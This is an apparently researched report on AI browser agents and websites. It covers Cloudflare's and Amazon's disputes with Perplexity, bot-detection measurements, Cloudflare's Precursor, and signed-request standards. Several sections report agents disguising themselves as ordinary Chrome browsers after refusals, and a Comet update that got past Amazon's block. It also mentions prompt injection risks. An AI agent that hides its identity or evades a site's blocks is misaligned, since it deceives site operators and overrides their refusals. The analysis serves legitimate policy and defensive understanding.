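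Zychlinski recommends that developers use one model to read untrusted pages and another to make decisions, so that instructions planted in a page don't reach the second model. Zychlinski also advises them to make agents blend in with human visitors. That would make it harder for hostile sites to single agents out, but it would be equally hard for a shop or newspaper that has a legitimate reason to know what is visiting.

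## Perplexity, Cloudflare and Amazon: disputes over agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers

Zychlinski's advice to make agents blend in is close to the public position of Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and makes the Comet browser. In a November 2025 blog post reproduced by Sneos (2025), the company wrote, "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." Cloudflare and Amazon have both accused Perplexity of deception. Cloudflare alleged that a Perplexity crawler posed as someone's Chrome browser, while Amazon's lawsuit concerns an agent inside a browser that Amazon's customers run themselves. Amazon says its technical block on Comet lasted less than a day. In August 2026, an appeals court found that the anti-hacking laws Amazon invoked probably don't apply to Perplexity.

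### Cloudflare's test with a new website

Perplexity has two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, which site owners can refuse by name. Cloudflare's blog post *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025) reports that Perplexity hid its identity when a site refused these bots.

To test this, Cloudflare set up a new website on a domain that no bot had crawled, disallowed Perplexity's known bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the site. Perplexity described the contents anyway. As with the unadvertised sites of Li and colleagues, nobody else had reason to visit, so a request that arrived after the question almost certainly came from Perplexity or a service working for it.

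Some site owners also had firewall rules against the two declared bots. On those sites, the follow-up requests were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, and their IP addresses were outside the ranges Perplexity publishes. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to look for the same pattern elsewhere, and counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day across tens of thousands of domains. The declared bots made another 20 to 25 million. If both figures are right, Perplexity disguised between 11% and 23% of its requests. Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

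Challenges worked better than blocking bots by name, which had failed here as it did in the French test. Cloudflare reported that its bot-scoring system classed the undeclared requests as automated and that they couldn't pass its challenges. But Cloudflare could count only the requests it recognised, so any that passed for human visits would be missing from that result.

### Perplexity's reply

According to PC Gamer, Perplexity said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud. Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day, or at most 1.5% of that traffic. It also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity.

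The explanation is plausible for the volume of requests. Customers of one cloud browser service would have similar fingerprints, so a fingerprint would identify the service but not the customer. The two companies' totals don't settle who is right. The test on the new website is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on attributing millions of requests to the right company.

Perplexity also argued that an assistant differs from a crawler because it fetches a page when a person has just asked about it, rather than collecting pages in bulk (Contrary Research, 2025). Fast Company Middle East notes that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt files but called it justified because a site willing to show a page to a person should show it to that person's bot.

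That may be a good reason for a site to treat the two kinds of visit differently, but it doesn't explain why an assistant would change its name after a refusal. In Cloudflare's test, ChatGPT also fetched pages for a user, and it stopped when the site refused. Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping* quotes Perplexity's complaint that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate for distinguishing between legitimate AI assistants and actual threats." That distinction is much easier to make when an assistant keeps its declared name.

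### A disguised crawler and a browser with an agent inside

If Cloudflare is right, the disguised requests were falsely labeled as coming from a Mac, but a server sent them, and the person who asked the question never opened the site.

Comet's agent runs locally, so its visits to Amazon come from the user's IP address and use the user's login. Educated Guesswork describes such an agent as acting "as you", using the same links, buttons and form fields. Comet is built on Chromium, and Chromium-based browsers often name Chrome in their request headers. Such a header would be roughly accurate about Comet's software, but it wouldn't show that a language model is choosing the clicks.

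In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon says Perplexity "purposely configured" Comet not to identify the agent's activity. Amazon alleges that Perplexity changed the browser to get past a block, and that its resemblance to Chrome isn't just a result of sharing Chrome's code.

### How long Amazon's block lasted

In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, according to a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, dated 31 October 2025 (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). By the lawyer's account, after Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms.

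Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in the summer of 2025 and contacted Perplexity in early August. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the request header, and bar them from pages that require a login. Perplexity refused to comply. PPC Land, citing the complaint, reports that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic".

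On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts. Within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier. Amazon raised the matter with Srinivas twice in September, then sent the letter, which gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November.

Kaba doesn't explain how Amazon recognised Comet. Amazon blocked the agent but also told the court that it couldn't distinguish the agent's activity from a human user's. Both can be true if the block relied on some feature of Comet that the update removed. Comet's browser fingerprint had few such features in the Davis test. Its behaviour was much easier to recognise, but a shop the size of Amazon would have to be very sure before turning customers away on that basis.

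Amazon went to court partly because its barrier had failed, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. A better barrier might have lasted longer, but Perplexity controls the browser and can update it at any time. Kaba complains that Amazon had to trace Comet's activity and build defences, then repeat the work after Perplexity got around them. A court order would apply to every later version of Comet.

### The anti-hacking laws and the March injunction

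Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its California counterpart, which prohibit unauthorised access to computer systems. It relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that Power Ventures' access to Facebook's computers was unauthorised because it continued after Facebook had blocked the company and told it in writing to stop. Kaba quotes the court's view that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse access once permission has been revoked.

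Under that precedent, even a barrier that fails can help a site's case, because it shows that the site had withdrawn permission, and getting around it shows that the other company knew this. Amazon's case also included its spending on detection, as Kaba listed the cost of investigating Comet and building defences among Amazon's losses.

Perplexity answered that its users had permission to shop on Amazon and that Comet acted with those users' permission. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) summarises a brief in which Perplexity argued that an agent shopping for someone does nothing different from that person using a browser.

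On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Amazon had to show, among other things, that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claims, according to Jones Day (2026), and relied on *Power Ventures*. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reports that she answered Perplexity's main argument by distinguishing a customer's permission from Amazon's. A customer who lets Comet into an account, which is on Amazon's computers, doesn't necessarily give it Amazon's permission.

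The order barred Perplexity from using agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

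### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They held that when someone tells Comet's agent to do something on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

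The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains unauthorised access. The judges took this to mean a person and treated the agent as a tool that a person uses (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, because only the user's computer connects to the store. The agent takes screenshots on that computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions on what to do next, according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

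The judges also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

This reasoning left the argument about permission mostly unresolved. Chesney had asked whether a user's permission was enough without Amazon's. The appeals court didn't have to answer that question, because it had decided that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon's computers.

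The decision may also protect local agents more than cloud agents. The maker of a cloud agent runs the browser that contacts the shop, so it has a weaker claim that only the user is accessing the site. The same weakness applies to the requests that Cloudflare complained about. No appeals court had ruled on AI agents under the CFAA before, and this one ruled on the facts of a single product at an early stage of the case. The court considered two statutes, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in saying that sites now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar." Sites can also still try to block agents by technical means.

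### The case after the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. That ended the injunction appeal in Perplexity's favour, but the lawsuit continues in the district court.

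Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, the latest step reported as of early December 2026. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit "something its own servers contradicted," according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The disputed statement could matter a great deal if it is about which computers contact Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that point.

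Constantin also reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. A contract claim doesn't require Amazon to show that Perplexity accessed its computers, but the people who accepted Amazon's terms are its customers. If the customers are the ones visiting the store, they may also be breaking those terms, and Amazon has little to gain from suing people who want to buy from it.

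Amazon meanwhile went back to technical blocking, and on the evening of 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon evidently recognised it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Whether these blocks will last longer than the one on Comet depends partly on whether the agents' makers try to get around them. Trying this is now less risky for the maker of a local agent than it was under Chesney's order.

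### Whether an agent should have to announce itself

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app is a separate business between the restaurant and the customer, while Comet uses the customer's account. Comet is closer to an assistant who phones in an order under the customer's name.

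The security risks give Amazon a better argument. Kaba cites published reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order could ask the customer to confirm it. The screenshots that helped Perplexity on appeal are also a reason for disclosure, because images of a customer's account may go to another company. The customer may have agreed to this, but Amazon has to deal with the complaints and refunds if something goes wrong.

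Perplexity's best argument is that a site could block an agent that identifies itself for commercial reasons. In the blog post, it says companies have no right to "discriminate against users based on which AI they've chosen". Amazon's conduct gives this some support. By November 2025 it had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, a bot that identifies itself when it fetches pages for people, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, as Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* points out. One of Amazon's objections to Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity says the lawsuit is really about protecting Amazon's advertising and upselling.

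Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to leave when told to, two demands that are often conflated in the dispute. Identification would do users little harm if sites treated agents reasonably. But as long as a site can refuse every agent that identifies itself, an agent that does so may be less useful to its owner than one that doesn't. Cloudflare's free controls seemed to create the same incentive against identification in the Davis test.

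A duty to disclose seems easiest to justify when an agent logs in and spends money, because mistakes are expensive and the site has to fix them. It is harder to justify when an agent only reads a public page. Justifying the duty would not by itself make anti-hacking law the right way to enforce it. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that liability of the kind Amazon sought would discourage journalism and research. Journalists and researchers also use automated tools on sites whose owners would prefer that they didn't. Signed requests could prove who operates an agent, but a law or an agreement would still be needed to establish when a site may refuse one.

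## What live websites detect and block

Most websites do much less than Amazon to keep automated visitors out. Two large tests in 2026 found that most homepages of popular sites let automated browsers in without a challenge, although nearly half the sites in one test ran scripts that check for automation. Cloudflare has brought the kind of behavioural detection studied in the laboratory to tens of thousands of sites, but its announcements don't include error rates.

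### Ten thousand popular homepages

Researchers who study web privacy and security often collect data with automated browsers, so they miss any site that blocks those browsers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured how many sites do this among the top 10,000 in Tranco, a popularity ranking. They used Playwright to open each homepage in Chromium and in Firefox, both with a visible window and without one ("headless"), without trying to hide the automation. The 40,000 visits ran from a data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026.

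The researchers counted a visit as blocked if the server returned one of three error codes, such as "forbidden". The last column of the table leaves out sites that returned neither a page nor a block, most of which the browser couldn't reach.

| Browser | Sites that blocked it | Share of all 10,000 | Share of sites that returned a page or a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 1,521 | 15.2% | 21.5% |
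| Chromium, with a window | 721 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 678 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with a window | 677 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

An error code can also come from a faulty server or a ban on visitors from some countries. Of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one browser, 919 returned a page that matched a known detection product. Another 353 blocked some browsers and admitted others, so they were probably reacting to the browser. Together these two groups make up 82% of the sites. The other 282 blocked every browser.

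Headless Chromium did worst mainly because its request headers reveal that it is headless. The researchers revisited 798 sites that had blocked only this browser, this time sending the headers of ordinary Chromium. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590, or about three quarters, let it in. Those sites had therefore relied on the headers, and the rest must have checked more than the headers.

The figures for browsers with a window are the better guide for browser agents, because a local agent usually runs in one. These figures may still be too high for local agents, which don't connect from a data centre. Blocking has probably become more common. In a 2020 study that Gundelach and colleagues cite, only 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium, although the two studies used different methods and lists of sites.

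### Sites that check for automation but don't block

The Bamberg team also recorded which browser properties each page read. Of the 7,944 sites with usable data, 34% read the automation property, and 46% made at least one check that only serves to detect automation. The property was positive in all four browsers, so about a third of the sites could have recognised all four. Yet the browsers with a window got into about 90% of the sites that responded.

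The researchers couldn't see what a site did after detecting an automated visit. It may record these visits only for its statistics, or wait to act until the visitor tries to log in or pay. Some checks also seem to be left over from the past, since nearly a third of the sites looked for traces of PhantomJS, a discontinued automation tool. A check is therefore weak evidence that a site's owner is worried about agents.

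The 46% is a lower bound because it counts only checks that run in the visitor's browser. Sites check the visitor's IP address and TLS fingerprint on their own servers, where the visitor can't observe the checks. If a site uses only these checks and lets the visitor in, it looks the same from outside as a site with no detection.

The blocking figures cover refusals whatever method led to them, but they would miss a site that sent a suspected bot an ordinary-looking page with some of the content missing. The researchers would have counted that visit as a success. They also visited only homepages. An earlier study found detection of one automated browser on 14% of front pages, and on 19% of sites when it included inner pages.

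Blocking depended much more on a site's hosting provider than on its popularity. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one of the browsers, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's, 16.3% on Amazon's and 5.1% on Google's. Cloudflare's free plans include bot detection by default, so many site owners may never have decided whether to use it. The 37.0% includes sites that blocked only headless Chromium, so it is compatible with the Davis test, in which six of seven agents finished their tasks despite Cloudflare's free controls.

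### DataDome's ten test bots

DataDome tested a larger sample in June 2026, sending ten kinds of bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites in 15 industries. Of these sites, 65.3% let all ten through without a block or a challenge, 32.3% stopped some of them, and only 2.4% stopped all ten (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

The summary of DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) groups the bots by type without describing each one. It mentions basic bots, bots that use a real browser, programs that falsely give an AI agent's name, and unspecified "advanced" types. Only 5.5% of the sites stopped every basic bot, and 3.1% stopped every real-browser bot.

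The real-browser bots are the closest to a browser agent, but the summary doesn't indicate that a language model controlled any of them. The test measures only how sites respond when an automated visitor arrives, because a homepage request gives them no typing or pointer movement to judge. A site that admits even basic bots on arrival would almost certainly admit an agent running in someone's own Chrome.

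DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits when websites look unprotected, and Rijo notes that nobody outside the company has audited its figures. Letting a bot onto a homepage also isn't necessarily a failure, since a shop may want as many visitors there as possible and protect only its login and payment pages. But the main finding is credible, because the Bamberg researchers, who had no product to sell, found that only about a fifth of the sites that responded blocked any of their four browsers. DataDome's equivalent figure is higher, at 34.7%, perhaps because it used ten different bots, which gave each site more chances to stop one.

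The downward trend DataDome reports is less convincing. It rated 8.4% of sites as fully protected in 2024, 2.8% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, and it attributes the decline to better tools for attackers. But in 2026 it also enlarged the sample and added new types of bot. Each added type makes it harder for a site to be rated fully protected, so the latest fall could have happened without any site weakening its defences.

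A website that uses a detection product may still miss most bots. According to DataDome (2025), widely used vendors' products caught between 6% and 42% of its test bots. Resemble AI, which offers its own detector, reported that six commercial tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while its own caught at least 98.8% (Rijo, 2026). Resemble AI didn't disclose how many agents it tested or how often its detector wrongly flags people, so the 98.8% figure is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy. Both DataDome and Resemble AI designed their own tests and compete with the companies whose products they tested.

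### How much traffic comes from agents

On DataDome customers' sites, people made 73.41% of requests in the year to June 2026, malicious bots 15.42%, and AI systems 1.25%. Other companies report very different totals. Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June, and Fortune (2026) attributes such differences to the lack of a standard way to measure bot traffic. DataDome's figures also leave out many bots because about 60% of its customers have another company's filter in front of its own.

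Most AI traffic comes from crawlers, not browser agents. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion AI requests between July and September 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter, and two Meta crawlers made half of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Requests from what DataDome calls agentic browsers grew from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, still only about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI requests.

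ChatGPT's cloud browser made 27.4 million of the September requests. Meta's Muse made 19.5 million in its first nine days of full availability (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). Both are cloud agents, the easiest kind to recognise. In a sample of Muse's requests, 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery networks. If DataDome mistook a local agent for a person, it would have counted the agent's requests as human. The traffic DataDome attributed to Comet fell 65% between July and September, which could mean that fewer people used Comet's agent or that DataDome recognised it less often.

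Because recognised agents are rare, it is risky to block visitors solely because a detector flags them. DataDome's annual figures imply about 350 billion requests a month from all sources, so agentic browsers made roughly one request in 6,000 in September. If a detector caught all of those and wrongly flagged one human request in 10,000, the rate DataDome advertises, it would flag about 58 million agent requests and 26 million human ones, so three in ten of its flags would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, because it combines figures from different months and one visit can involve many requests.

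Agents may be much more common on particular pages. In the Muse sample, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages, mostly forms but also others such as logins and shopping carts. DataDome counted 99.7 million AI requests to login pages in June 2026, up from 11.9 million in January. Most of that increase probably came from AI software other than browser agents, since DataDome counted only 12.5 million agentic-browser requests to pages of every kind in August.

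Some of those requests will have come from assistants checking an order for a customer. Abu-Fadel reports that in a survey by Fingerprint, which sells device identification, 40% of 300 leaders at US financial firms said their main fear was losing customers by accidentally blocking legitimate assistants. DataDome's Jerome Segura says companies' defences are "still largely built around binary choices" (quoted in Pogorelec (2026), *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*), which makes that mistake more likely.

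Sites that act against AI traffic often stop the bots that identify themselves. Akamai's customers acted against ChatGPT-User more often than any other AI bot between August and early October 2025, according to the company's *AI Pulse* (2025).

Castle, another detection company, argues in *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* that failing to stop conventional bots is a more pressing problem than agents.

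### Precursor: judging the whole session

On 13 July 2026, Cloudflare began offering customers Precursor, a system that uses the kind of evidence that worked best in the Davis test. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system assesses a visitor's behaviour throughout a session. It replaces a script that ran its checks only once.

Precursor adds a script to the pages of participating sites. The script records pointer movement, typing rhythm, whether the page is visible and other signals, and sends them to Cloudflare at regular intervals (Elmore and Wolters, *Introducing Precursor*). Cloudflare then looks for contradictions between the records, such as pointer activity on a page that was hidden (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The results feed into the visitor's bot score, and the evidence accumulates for the whole session, even if the visitor reloads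 the page. A site can use Precursor to observe visitors in the background or to challenge anyone who doesn't yet have a verified session.

Elmore and Wolters argue that automation can already look legitimate for short periods and pass a single CAPTCHA, but that imitating human behaviour consistently over a whole visit is much harder. Laboratory results partly support this. Longer observation helped the behavioural classifier in the Davis test, and a system that follows the whole session could also measure the unnatural pauses that remained in Nilforushan and colleagues' most convincing agent. But the launch post's example is a mouse-automation program that moves the pointer in perfectly straight lines, which is far easier to detect than an agent that replays human movements.

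Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones in 24 hours, a few weeks after the launch. A zone is roughly one customer's domain, so the average was about 2,800 evaluations per domain. Precursor can evaluate the same session repeatedly, so the total isn't a count of visitors. It also doesn't show how many agents the system found.

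Elmore and Wolters write that Precursor makes detection more precise and interrupts legitimate users less often. Neither post gives a false positive rate, a recall figure or a comparison with the earlier script. At this scale, one mistake in 10,000 evaluations would produce about 20,600 mistakes a day. Cloudflare would have difficulty measuring its error rate on live websites because it usually can't check whether a visitor was a person or an agent. It would need test sessions from known people and agents, as in the laboratory studies, but with a much wider range of people.

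That range would have to include people who navigate by keyboard, since the launch post describes human movement in terms of the wrist's arc and the hand's tremor. Cloudflare may well allow for them, but a site owner can't tell without error rates for different groups.

Collecting the extra evidence also means monitoring every visitor more closely. CyberInsider calls Precursor a "significant expansion of client-side monitoring". Elmore and Wolters respond to such concerns by saying that the script records when keys are pressed but not which keys, and that Cloudflare doesn't connect the data to login identities or lasting profiles.

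### Sessions shared by a person and an agent

Lee and Elmore report that Precursor's early data also showed sessions that switched from human to automated behaviour and back. In their example, someone browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an assistant. This is easy with a local agent because it can take over in the same browser, with the same items in the cart.

Lee and Elmore don't report how common these sessions are. They infer the change from behaviour, so the finding depends on Precursor correctly telling people from agents. A person whose password manager fills in a form might briefly look like an agent. Such sessions very likely exist, though, since several agents are designed to let the user step in.

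Sessions shared by a person and an agent are hard to classify with the methods in the laboratory studies, which gave each session a single label. In a ten-minute visit with one minute of agent activity, the person's typing and scrolling would dominate any average over the session. A test at the start of the visit would also miss an agent that began acting later. A detector would have to judge short stretches of behaviour separately, so it would have less data for each decision.

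Blocking a mixed session also costs the site more, because a shop that ends the visit when an agent starts the checkout loses a customer who has already chosen what to buy. Asking the person to confirm the order could save the sale.

### Responses other than blocking

Lee and Elmore want sites to stop giving bots the same response every time. If a site always returns an error page, a bot's developer can change one thing at a time and see immediately which change worked. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem", by analogy with bacteria that become resistant to a drug. Their post describes several alternatives, which Cloudflare planned to release towards the end of 2026.

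A site can choose at random between blocking a suspected bot, challenging it and letting it in. The bot's developer then can't tell whether an attempt succeeded because of a change to the bot or by chance, and needs many more attempts to find out. For example, if a site admits suspected bots a third of the time, a bot that hasn't improved will get in twice in a row about 11% of the time. The site has to let in some of the traffic it wanted to stop, so the method suits a product page better than a login page.

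Websites can also send unwanted bots into what Cloudflare calls AI Labyrinth. In one version, the bot follows links through an endless series of generated pages, which wastes its operator's computing resources. In the second, it gets a summary meant to be useless for training AI models. In the third, it gets false information, such as invented prices or stock levels.

If a site mistakes a customer for a bot, showing them false information could do more harm than blocking them. Unlike a blocked customer, one who sees an invented price may not realize anything is wrong and may buy elsewhere. Serving false information therefore requires a lower false positive rate than an ordinary challenge, which a person can pass.

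Lee and Elmore propose a queue for welcome agents. A shop could limit how many requests these agents make at once without refusing them, which would help if it mainly objects to the load on its servers.

Cloudflare also plans to replace its machine-learning detector. Until now, it has released the detector in numbered versions, but Lee and Elmore write that bots can adapt within hours or even minutes. The replacement, Adaptive Intelligence, is supposed to learn continuously from new traffic, which would also help it keep up with ordinary updates to the agents.

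A detector that learns from live traffic can reinforce its own mistakes. If it uses its earlier decisions as labels, an agent it once misclassified as human becomes an example of human behaviour. Agent operators could try to cause this deliberately by sending misleading traffic. Cloudflare can reduce the risk by using visits whose source it knows, such as those from agents that sign their requests, but these are the agents that least need detecting. Constant changes to the detector would also make outside testing harder, because a measured error rate might no longer apply a week later.

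## Signed identity and anonymous credentials as alternatives to detection

Detection requires a website to infer what is visiting, but a visitor could instead prove something about itself. ChatGPT Agent uses Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard in which an agent signs its requests so that a site can check which service they come from. An anonymous credential lets a visitor show that it passed an earlier check without revealing who it is. Signatures work well against impostors who use a known agent's name, but neither method helps a site recognise an agent that looks like an ordinary browser and offers no proof.

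### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of keys. The operator signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the process:

1. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls, usually a fixed location on its own domain.
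2. For each request, the agent's software signs a short text containing the domain of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the signature's creation and expiry times.
3. The software sends the signature in the request's headers, with the key's address and a list of what the signature covers.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

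The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts. A site can run the check on the first request, without waiting to collect behavioural evidence.

The minimum signature covers the site's domain but not the page or the action. Someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. Operators can also sign the page's address and the contents of a form, but the standard leaves both optional. This is reasonable for a crawler, since most automated requests only fetch pages, but an agent that places orders has more reason to sign what it submits.

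If someone steals a private key, the operator can revoke it only by removing the public key from its published list and waiting for each site's saved copy to expire.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the request. If the address is on OpenAI's domain, that is good evidence that the request came from OpenAI's service. But Meunier and Major, who wrote the standard, note that a signature by itself "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A scammer can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then move to another domain if a site blocks the first. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not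 Identity*, similarly warns that knowing who a visitor is doesn't settle whether to let it in.

The signature also doesn't show what the user wanted. If ChatGPT Agent sends a signed request to buy a ticket, the seller still can't tell whether the customer asked for that ticket. An agent following instructions planted on a hostile page would sign its requests as usual. Web Bot Auth leaves user permission to other standards. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on payment schemes that use the same kind of signature.

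*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, advises organisations to check separately who sent an agent and what that person allowed it to do, and then to apply their own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. These limits are useful even when an agent doesn't identify itself, because they apply to the action regardless of who takes it.

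Many people share one agent, so a site that blocks the agent's signature because of one abusive user also blocks all the others. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from the server. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from data, such as an account number, that doesn't directly reveal that data. But if an agent sent the same code to every site, the sites could combine their records of that person's visits. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people for much the same reason.

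### Who signs

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group on it that October. According to IETF minutes (2025), Eric Rescorla and two other engineers objected to the documents in November and asked the group to define the problem first. The group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, but several companies already use it.

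Few agents signed their requests at first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only ChatGPT Agent did. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI. Six explicitly used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

Adoption has since grown. Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent and calls this experimental. Amazon signs the browser traffic of agents that other companies run on its AgentCore platform. DataDome discovered that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

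Most of this signing happens in the cloud. In the Davis test, ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, but the local agents Atlas, Browser Use and Skyvern did not. Signing is probably harder for a local agent. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it puts the key in an installed program, someone can extract it and sign as that agent. A separate key for each installation would avoid this but could identify the user. The company could instead sign each request on its servers, but it would then learn which sites the user visits. That may be a small loss of privacy with an agent like Comet, which already sends screenshots to its maker.

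### What happens when sites rely on names

Without signatures, a site that wants to treat agents separately often has to identify them by the name in the request header. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two cases in which this failed. Both come from Cequence Security, which sells bot protection and doesn't identify the websites or agents involved.

In the first case, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October 2026 under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords (credential stuffing). The fake agent made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

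A signature check could have stopped these visits, because the attackers didn't have the real agent's private key. But a site can safely reject every unsigned visit under an agent's name only if the real agent always signs. Google and Meta sign only some of their agents' requests, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is an impostor. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and to treat signatures as additional evidence. In this case the marketplace could tell that something was wrong without a signature, because the visits consisted entirely of failed logins, which a genuine customer's assistant wouldn't produce.

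The second case was the reverse. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared at a telecom carrier. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The software behind it logged in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts, while presenting itself as a desktop browser. The speed of its browser updates exposed it. When a new version came out, about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, whereas the carrier's customers took about two weeks.

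Such a sudden change suggests that one operator was managing all the browsers. The link to the new agent is less certain because it depends mainly on timing. Either way, a signature check would not have exposed this visitor, because it never claimed to be an agent. Meunier and Major write that site operators learn nothing from a missing signature, since most requests don't have one.

Cequence classed more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious. The carrier monitored the traffic but let it continue, so looking like a browser did not disadvantage the agent.

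### Whether signing improves access

Signing improves an agent's access only if more sites admit it with a signature than without one. Local agents have little to gain, since Cloudflare's free controls already let them through in the Davis test. A signature would also give sites an easy way to refuse them. Cloud agents have more to gain because some sites already distrust their data-centre addresses. This may be another reason why cloud agents do most of the signing.

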